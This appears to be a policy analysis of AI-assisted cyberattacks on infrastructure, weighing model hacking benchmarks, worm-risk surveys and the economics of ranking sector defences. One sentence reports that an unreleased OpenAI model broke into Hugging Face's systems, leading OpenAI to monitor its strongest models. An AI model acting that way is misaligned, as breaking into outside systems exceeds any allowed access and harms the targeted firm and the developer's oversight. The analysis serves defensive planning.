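Tests on real software and hardware show lower success rates. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the easy, medium and hard ones. If AI remains unable to breach the hardest targets, it will mostly lead to attacks on more firms that are poorly protected.

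Reports from defenders fit that pattern. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency says these attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, but that AI made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing what the attackers want. In early November, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software companies were finding and fixing many more, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

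### Depth and length

An intruder in a company's office computers can stop billing or ordering. To cut off most of a utility's supply, the attacker usually has to affect the industrial systems that run pumps, turbines or valves, unless the company shuts them down itself, as Colonial Pipeline did. Evidence about AI and industrial systems is more limited than evidence about office networks, but it supports the same conclusion.

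A later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Astra models later had a much higher success rate on Zero Energy, but they are newer and the test was different, so the comparison doesn't show that industrial systems are harder to attack.

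*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested whether ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given goal. In 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others, which Frenos considered among the most advanced, succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. Among the models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded 36% of the time and the best American one 5%.

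Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check why some advanced ones did so badly. They may have refused to help, in which case their results would reflect safeguards more than ability. Planning an attack is also much easier than causing an outage, because industrial sites differ from one another and operators can often run equipment by hand. Frenos sells security for such sites, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. However, Sabin notes that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service.

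How long an outage lasts depends mostly on how fast people can repair what failed. Technicians had to visit crashed computers after the CrowdStrike update, and some refrigeration units needed physical changes. AI could lengthen an outage if it helped attackers return after each repair or damage equipment that takes months to replace. AISI's test provides no evidence on either point, and AI can also help defenders find and fix the fault. The evidence that AI makes attacks broader is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes outages longer. But broader attacks can also lengthen outages, because many victims compete for the same repair crews and spare parts.

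### Worms

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. It is the clearest example of an attack that can reach more computers with almost no extra effort from the attacker, since each infected machine spreads it further. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for GovAI, estimates what would happen if AI helped more people build worms that destroy or lock data.

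Halstead and Righetti start from two 2017 worms, NotPetya and WannaCry, and estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage. Both worms could have done more damage, because WannaCry contained a flaw that let a defender stop it after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had aimed it at Ukraine. They estimate that worst-case versions would cause around $100 billion in damage, about a third of one day's world output.

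The main obstacle to building such a worm is obtaining an "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software without any action by the user. Both 2017 worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and an unknown group had leaked less than three months earlier. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. States have carried out the recent major attacks, but individuals might start releasing such worms again if AI made elite exploits easy to develop.

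To put numbers on this, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with a strong record in forecasting. They asked them to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the model with no safeguards. The main results were:

- The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.
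- Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.
- A separate risk model gave an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm alone.

These figures are rough because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm. The estimates are also conditional on AI reaching the assumed ability, which the median expert expected in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. The survey ended before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates too late. They do not think the condition has been met, because nobody has released a model of that ability without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that such a release would meet it.

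Respondents expected safeguards to reduce the risk mainly by stopping less skilled attackers. They also saw some benefit in giving defenders a model four months before its public release, though several doubted that four months was enough. The refrigeration attacks support that doubt, since owners in other countries left vulnerable controllers online for three weeks after the French attack.

Damage estimates for past worms also mostly add up victims' losses, so they may miss part of how hitting many firms at once affects a production network. In the NotPetya attack, having several suppliers in the victim's industry protected customers. A worm that stopped most of those suppliers at once would remove that protection.

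### A world trade model of AI-driven attacks

Osman and El-Gendy, in *Interconnected and resilient* (2024), calculate what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to world trade. They use a computable general equilibrium model, a system of equations in which households, firms and regions respond to one another's prices. They impose the attacks on the model as disruptions of trade routes, in scenarios of different severity.

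*Exports between US and China could see sharp declines from AI-powered cyberattacks*, by Chik, describes a scenario in which China's exports fall by 8.2% and US exports by 5.6%. In a severe scenario, Chinese exports to the United States fall by almost a quarter, according to ComplexDiscovery. China loses more because it depends heavily on American buyers, while the United States sells to a wider range of countries. Losses are much smaller when the researchers assume that firms can adapt their production and that countries have more trading partners.

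The direction of these results is plausible and consistent with the evidence that alternative partners limit losses. Their size depends on the assumed disruption. World trade in goods fell by about 5% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, so an 8.2% fall in a large country's exports would be extreme. An attack would need to be far broader or longer than NotPetya to produce this scenario.

A trade model of this kind starts from blocked trade and gives the same result whether AI, ordinary hackers or a storm caused the blockage. To estimate what AI adds, a researcher would need evidence from outside the model that AI makes such blockages larger or more likely.

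The historical case for AI's role is also wrong about NotPetya, the most expensive broad attack on record. Osman and El-Gendy write that "AI-enhanced propagation techniques" fueled it, but the worm spread so fast because of the leaked American exploits that Halstead and Righetti describe, which involved no AI. NotPetya also doesn't meet Osman and El-Gendy's own definition of an AI-driven attack, because it only followed fixed instructions and their definition requires software that uses AI to improve its effectiveness or adapt.

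## Choosing what to defend first

A government or company with a limited security budget has to choose which sectors to protect and how. The size of the possible loss is only part of what it needs to know, because some large losses are very unlikely:

expected loss per year = chance of a successful attack in a year × loss if it succeeds

The sector with the highest expected loss is not automatically the best place to spend, because it may be expensive to protect. The options should be ranked by how much expected loss each dollar removes:

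value of a defense = (expected loss without it − expected loss with it) / cost of the defense

### An example with three sectors

Suppose attacks can disable retail, power or payments. The figures in this example are invented. Retail has a sales share of 6%, an elasticity of substitution of 0.9 and an outage of seven days. Power has a sales share of 4% and payments 1%, and both have an elasticity of 0.2 and an outage of three days.

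The formula from the earlier electricity example gives the loss for each day. With 80% of power lost, GDP falls by 55.7% for three days, a loss of 1.67 days of GDP. The results for all three sectors, in days of GDP, are:

| Supply lost | Retail | Power | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

The order in which to defend sectors depends on how deep the outage is. Retail comes first for a shallow outage because it has the largest sales share and takes longest to recover. Power overtakes retail when about 47% of supply is lost, and payments overtake retail at about 69%. Under the sales rule, retail comes first at every depth, with an estimated loss 3.5 times that of a power outage and 14 times that of a payments outage.

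These figures don't account for catch-up production or any buffers. This matters most for payments, because cash and credit usually keep trade going for the first few days. A loss of 1.17 days is plausible only if the attack also stops cash machines and sellers refuse credit.

Nobody knows in advance how deep an attack will be, so the ranking should cover several depths, each weighted by its chance. Suppose each sector has a 10% chance per year of a 10% outage, and a much smaller chance of an 80% outage. In an economy that produces $1 trillion a year, or $2.74 billion a day, the expected yearly losses are:

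| Chance of the 80% outage | Retail | Power | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | $14 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| 1 in 250 per year | $20 million | $23 million | $14 million |

The power sector moves from second place to first even though nothing about its customers has changed. AI could cause a shift like this. A sector loses most of its supply only when many of its firms fail together, and there is fairly strong evidence that AI helps attackers hit many firms at once.

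### What each kind of defense changes

Some defenses make a successful attack less likely, while others limit the damage once an attack has succeeded:

| Defense | Chance of success | Depth and breadth | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what AI models will do | Lower, mainly for less skilled attackers | Fewer firms hit at once, if attackers need the model | No effect |
| Early access to strong models for defenders | Lower once owners install the fixes | Lower where many firms share the repaired software | Slightly shorter if AI helps to find the fault |
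| Hardening of operators | Lower | Lower if office and industrial systems are separate | Little effect |
| Spare parts and manual fallback | No direct effect | Lower | Shorter |

The power sector shows how much each change could be worth. Suppose the chance of an 80% outage lasting three days is 1% per year:

| Measure | Expected loss per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $46 million | – |
| Repairs take two days instead of three | $31 million | $15 million |
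| Chance of success halved | $23 million | $23 million |
| Half of supply kept running instead of a fifth | $9 million | $37 million |
| Chance halved and half of supply kept running | $5 million | $41 million |

Keeping more supply running saves the most here because losses rise steeply as the supply cut deepens. The same improvement removes 80% of the loss in power and 91% in payments, but only 58% in retail. The first part of the improvement also saves the most. Raising the surviving supply of power from 20% to 30% saves $1.6 billion per attack, while raising it from 40% to 50% saves $0.8 billion. A modest fallback that serves the most important users can therefore save more than its size suggests.

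The savings from different defenses overlap, so a planner cannot add them up. Halving the chance of an attack saves $23 million if no other defense is in place, but less than $5 million if half of the supply can already keep running during an attack.

The costs are harder to estimate. Limits on AI models protect every sector at once, and the developer pays most of the cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its strongest models uses about 20% extra computing power. OpenAI adopted the monitoring after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Limits have little effect on attackers who use models that anyone can download, and *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (Axios, 2026) reports that those models are improving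 quickly. Limits can also obstruct defenders. Surnow, in an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites security researchers who complain that the limits have made public models nearly useless for their work.

Spare parts and manual fallback work whatever the cause of an outage. The largest blackouts on record were caused by accidents or bad weather, so equipment that shortens an outage would be useful even if no attacker ever struck. Manual operation has also helped after attacks, as when Maersk's staff handled most of its cargo by hand. Yet OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among decades-old security problems.

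### Why owners spend too little

In the example, the power company loses $263 million of sales during an 80% outage lasting three days, while the economy loses $4.6 billion. Payment companies lose $66 million, compared with a national loss of $3.2 billion. The gap is much smaller for retailers, which lose $0.9 billion compared with a national loss of $1.9 billion.

These gaps matter because a company weighs the cost of security against its own losses. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under fairly general conditions, the best amount to spend on protecting a system is at most 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss from a breach. With a 1% chance of attack, the power company's own expected loss is $2.6 million a year, so it should spend at most about $1 million. If the whole economy's loss is counted, the limit is about $17 million. Public money or regulation is therefore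 most useful for payments and power, where owners bear only 2% to 6% of the damage, while retailers have much better reasons to protect themselves.

Liability would also narrow the gap by making companies pay for more of the harm their failures cause. Surnow notes that several government bodies sued Change Healthcare after its 2024 attack for failing to protect patients' data. But she argues that punishing victims who took reasonable care is unfair when the fault lies in software they bought, and that US law has no clear precedent for making the supplier pay. Lawsuits over stolen data also do little to make companies account for the output their customers lose.

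### Who gets the strongest models first

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Cisco and CrowdStrike, but also included JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

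Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project in June, including more from power, water, health care and communications. Many of the new organizations maintain software that others depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Choosing partners this way favors breadth, which fits the evidence that shared components can make many firms fail together. But the number of people affected is a poor guide to lost output. A flaw in a popular web browser affects more people than a flaw in a regional grid's control software, but it may reduce output less because people can switch browsers in minutes.

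Surnow objects that the program left out the firms likely to suffer most. Only about 50 organizations had access for the first two months, and the later group of about 200 was still mostly multinational companies. Small firms may also not be able to pay for the computing or for staff who can use it. She adds that the White House tried to keep foreign firms from using the model. The time between when a flaw is published and when attackers use it has shrunk from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026, so a firm that installs updates once a month is exposed for weeks.

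The economics of production networks supports only part of this objection. If a small shop fails, its rivals usually make up the lost sales, so the national loss is tiny even if the owner is ruined. Repairing widely used software also protects small customers who never use the model, if they install the update. Her objection is much stronger for small organizations without rivals, such as a town's water utility or the only maker of a custom part, because their customers cannot switch. Leaving these organizations out can cause losses much larger than their sales.

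Surnow proposes "security-as-a-service", in which an AI company or a trusted third party scans a small firm's systems without giving the firm the model. OpenAI has planned something similar that would reach hospitals, water utilities and towns through security contractors. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this moves more of the risk of oversight onto the contractors. Contractors also create a new shared weakness, because an attacker who breaks into one that serves hundreds of utilities may reach all of them.

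Access has since widened. Anthropic began offering a later model, Claude Mythos 5, through its own security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). At the end of November, vetted security teams in the US public sector gained access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has promised $1 billion over about six months for water systems, grid operators, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

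That program's priorities are close to what the ranking rule suggests, since it targets local monopolies that cannot afford enough protection. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the support comes as credits, access and training rather than cash. A utility can't use it to buy a spare transformer. Axios reports that many operators also need more workers who know how to protect physical equipment.

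Finding flaws has turned out to be easier than getting them repaired. Some of the early participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Anthropic describes the slow steps as checking the flaws, reporting them and installing repairs. A repair doesn't reduce the chance of a successful attack until the owner installs it, and publishing it may increase that chance in the meantime by showing attackers where the flaw is.

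### Official lists of critical sectors

A US law of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* sets out four tests that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed for adding a sector to the official list:

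1. The sector is a group of assets, systems or networks with common functions.
2. Its disruption would be debilitating.
3. Existing rules do not manage its risks adequately.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that comes with being on the list.

The second test concerns the size of the loss, while the third and fourth come close to measuring what extra defense would achieve. None of them accounts for how likely an attack is or what protection would cost.

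The list has 16 sectors, including energy, financial services, transportation and water. It also includes commercial facilities, which covers shops, so both Walmart and the electric grid belong to critical sectors. The list does not rank the sectors. It helps decide which agency is responsible for which industry, but an official with a fixed budget also needs weights. These weights should apply to functions within sectors, because a chain of shops and the warehouses that supply most of a country's food may appear under the same heading, even though losing the warehouses would do far more harm.

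Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the president to add AI as a sector, because a few companies build the models that many others rely on. A failure could affect many firms at once, which is a good argument for adding it. How badly it would affect them is less certain, since that depends on how much work would stop if the models were unavailable for several days. Many offices could go back to older methods today, but fewer will be able to as firms dismiss the people who know them.

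### Thresholds in dollars

Some AI developers and lawmakers use damage thresholds to decide which dangers need special safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For attacks on the grid, GovAI suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold than $100 billion.

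A fixed amount is hard to apply when losses climb steeply with depth. The United States produces about $86 billion a day. With electricity's sales share at 4% and an elasticity of 0.2, a three-day national outage would cost:

| Electricity lost | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|
| 50% | $29 billion |
| 60% | $53 billion |
| 70% | $92 billion |
| 80% | $143 billion |

Losses cross a $100 billion threshold at a depth of about 72%, and no one planning for an attack could predict its depth that precisely. The elasticity is an even bigger problem, because it can determine whether the same attack falls above or below the threshold, and economists have not measured it for electricity in a sudden blackout. The 80% outage costs $35 billion at an elasticity of 0.5 and $16 billion at 1.

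A blackout that deep would probably kill many people and might meet the legal threshold that way. But the wording of the law can also exclude costly outages. California's dollar threshold counts property damage, so an outage that stops factories without breaking anything might add very little to the total. The EU's AI Act sets no monetary threshold for a serious incident. Its definition includes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, but most outages are reversible, however expensive they are.

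A threshold also gives no weight to anything below it. An attack that costs $9 billion every year does more harm over time than one that costs $100 billion every 50 years, but only the second meets a $100 billion threshold. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

The case for fixed thresholds is that they are simple and public, and that a rule needs a line somewhere. OpenAI also uses its dollar figure only to choose which kinds of danger to track, and bases the triggers for safeguards on what a model can do. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Testers can check for that ability, but nobody can test a model for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

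This approach also has difficulties. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level, and the company released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI had already decided to rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted the models the company was building.

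For infrastructure, a physical threshold would be more practical than a monetary one. A regulator could set it at ten million people without power for a week, or at half of a country's card and bank payments stopped for three days. Officials could see within hours whether an event was approaching it. To compare the threshold with other dangers, economists could convert it into a range of losses and state the elasticity they assumed.

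### When attackers choose another target

Defending one target may only send attackers to the next. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, provide a starting point, with an attacker who decides how hard to try after seeing the defenses. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker gains G from a success and pays c for each attempt. No attempt is worthwhile once

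s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

In one of their examples, the attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both 10, and an attempt and a unit of protection each cost 1. Without protection, each attempt succeeds 75% of the time. With z units of protection, the chance of success falls to 0.75/(1 + z). The attacker gives up when that chance reaches 9.5%, which takes 6.9 units of protection.

A defender who ignored the attacker's reaction would spend 1.7 and reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds to 27%. The attacker would then try almost four times instead of twice and would succeed 69% of the time. Including the spending, this partial protection would have an expected cost of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for deterring the attacker altogether.

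The best budget can also change abruptly when attacks become slightly more likely to succeed. Suppose protection costs 1.5 per unit. If each attempt on the undefended system succeeds 65% of the time, the defender should spend 8.7 and deter the attacker. If it succeeds 70% of the time, deterrence costs too much, and the defender should spend about 0.5 and accept the risk.

Cheaper attacks make deterrence much harder. If AI cut the cost of an attempt to a tenth, the attacker in the original example would give up only when the chance of success fell to 1%. That would take 74 units of protection, more than seven times the loss at stake. Because the formula depends on the ratio c/G, a tenfold cut in the attacker's gain would offset the lower cost. Fallback systems reduce the gain for an attacker who wants to cause damage, because they make outages shorter and less severe.

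Ebel and Mitra model a single target, so they don't capture an attacker who switches targets, but the three-sector example can. Suppose an attacker wants to do the most damage, can attempt one 80% outage, and has a 10% chance of success in any sector. The best target is power, with an expected loss of 0.17 days of GDP. If the government halves the chance of success against power, the attacker switches to payments, where the expected loss is 0.12 days. The defense therefore reduces the expected loss by 30%, not by half.

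Attackers' ability to switch targets therefore weakens a defense but doesn't cancel it, because the new target was less attractive to begin with. Reducing the risk in the most dangerous sectors together works better. Cutting the chance of a successful attack to 4.2% in power and 6% in payments, while leaving retail unchanged, makes the three sectors equally attractive. The expected loss from attacking any of them is then 0.07 days, which is 58% below the starting point. Criminals seeking ransom choose targets in a different order because they look for victims who will pay quickly.

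### When probabilities differ more than losses

In the example, an 80% outage in power costs 2.4 times as much as one in retail. If a deep attack on retail is more than 2.4 times as likely as one on power, retail should be defended first. Real probabilities could easily differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, since grids have spare capacity and engineers working to restore them, and many shops have neither. On this view, the elasticities hardly affect the ranking.

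This serious objection is the reason to state a break-even ratio next to any ranking. An official can then see that power still comes first if deep attacks on retail are twice as likely, but not if they are ten times as likely. The probabilities are also less stable than the loss estimates. New AI models can change them within months, as happened to the forecasts of AI-built worms, while sales shares and transformer replacement times change slowly. A ranking of losses is worth keeping up to date so that planners can combine it with new estimates of the threat.

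### What to publish

A public ranking might help attackers choose targets. In Axios' *The Big One*, Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, named utilities, communications, health care and logistics as likely targets. He said he did not want to "give the bad guys all the ideas", but that they probably already had them.

Publishing which sectors matter most would tell attackers little, since people already know that power cuts are harmful. A list of the most critical firms, or of the software they share, would save an attacker a great deal of work, because size did not identify the 32 Hungarian companies whose failure would do the most damage. Governments could publish the method and the sector results, and give the names only to the firms concerned and those who protect them.

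### General or sector-specific defenses

Mandia also expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because attackers would waste their best tools by using them on everything. If defenders cannot tell which industry will be hit, measures that protect all of them look attractive. Suppose each of the three sectors in the example has a 1% yearly chance of an 80% outage, for a total expected loss of $97 million a year. A general measure that lowers every chance by a quarter saves $24 million, slightly more than halving the chance in power alone would save. With 16 sectors, the general measure would be clearly better at the same cost.

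General measures of this kind include repairing common software, limiting AI misuse, and sharing information about attacks. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* also proposes a physical operations center where agencies could coordinate repairs if digital communications fail. CISA currently coordinates the response but lacks clear authority to direct other agencies. The center might shorten outages in any sector.

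*Tipping the Scales (2025)* warns that defenders may be unable to afford the strongest AI across all their systems, while an attacker needs to pay for only the part under attack. That is a reason to use cheap general measures everywhere and reserve expensive ones for the sectors where a deep outage costs most. General measures can also fail everywhere at once, for example when someone releases a strong model without safeguards. Spare transformers, paper procedures and staff who can run a pumping station by hand would still work then, but each has to suit its own sector.
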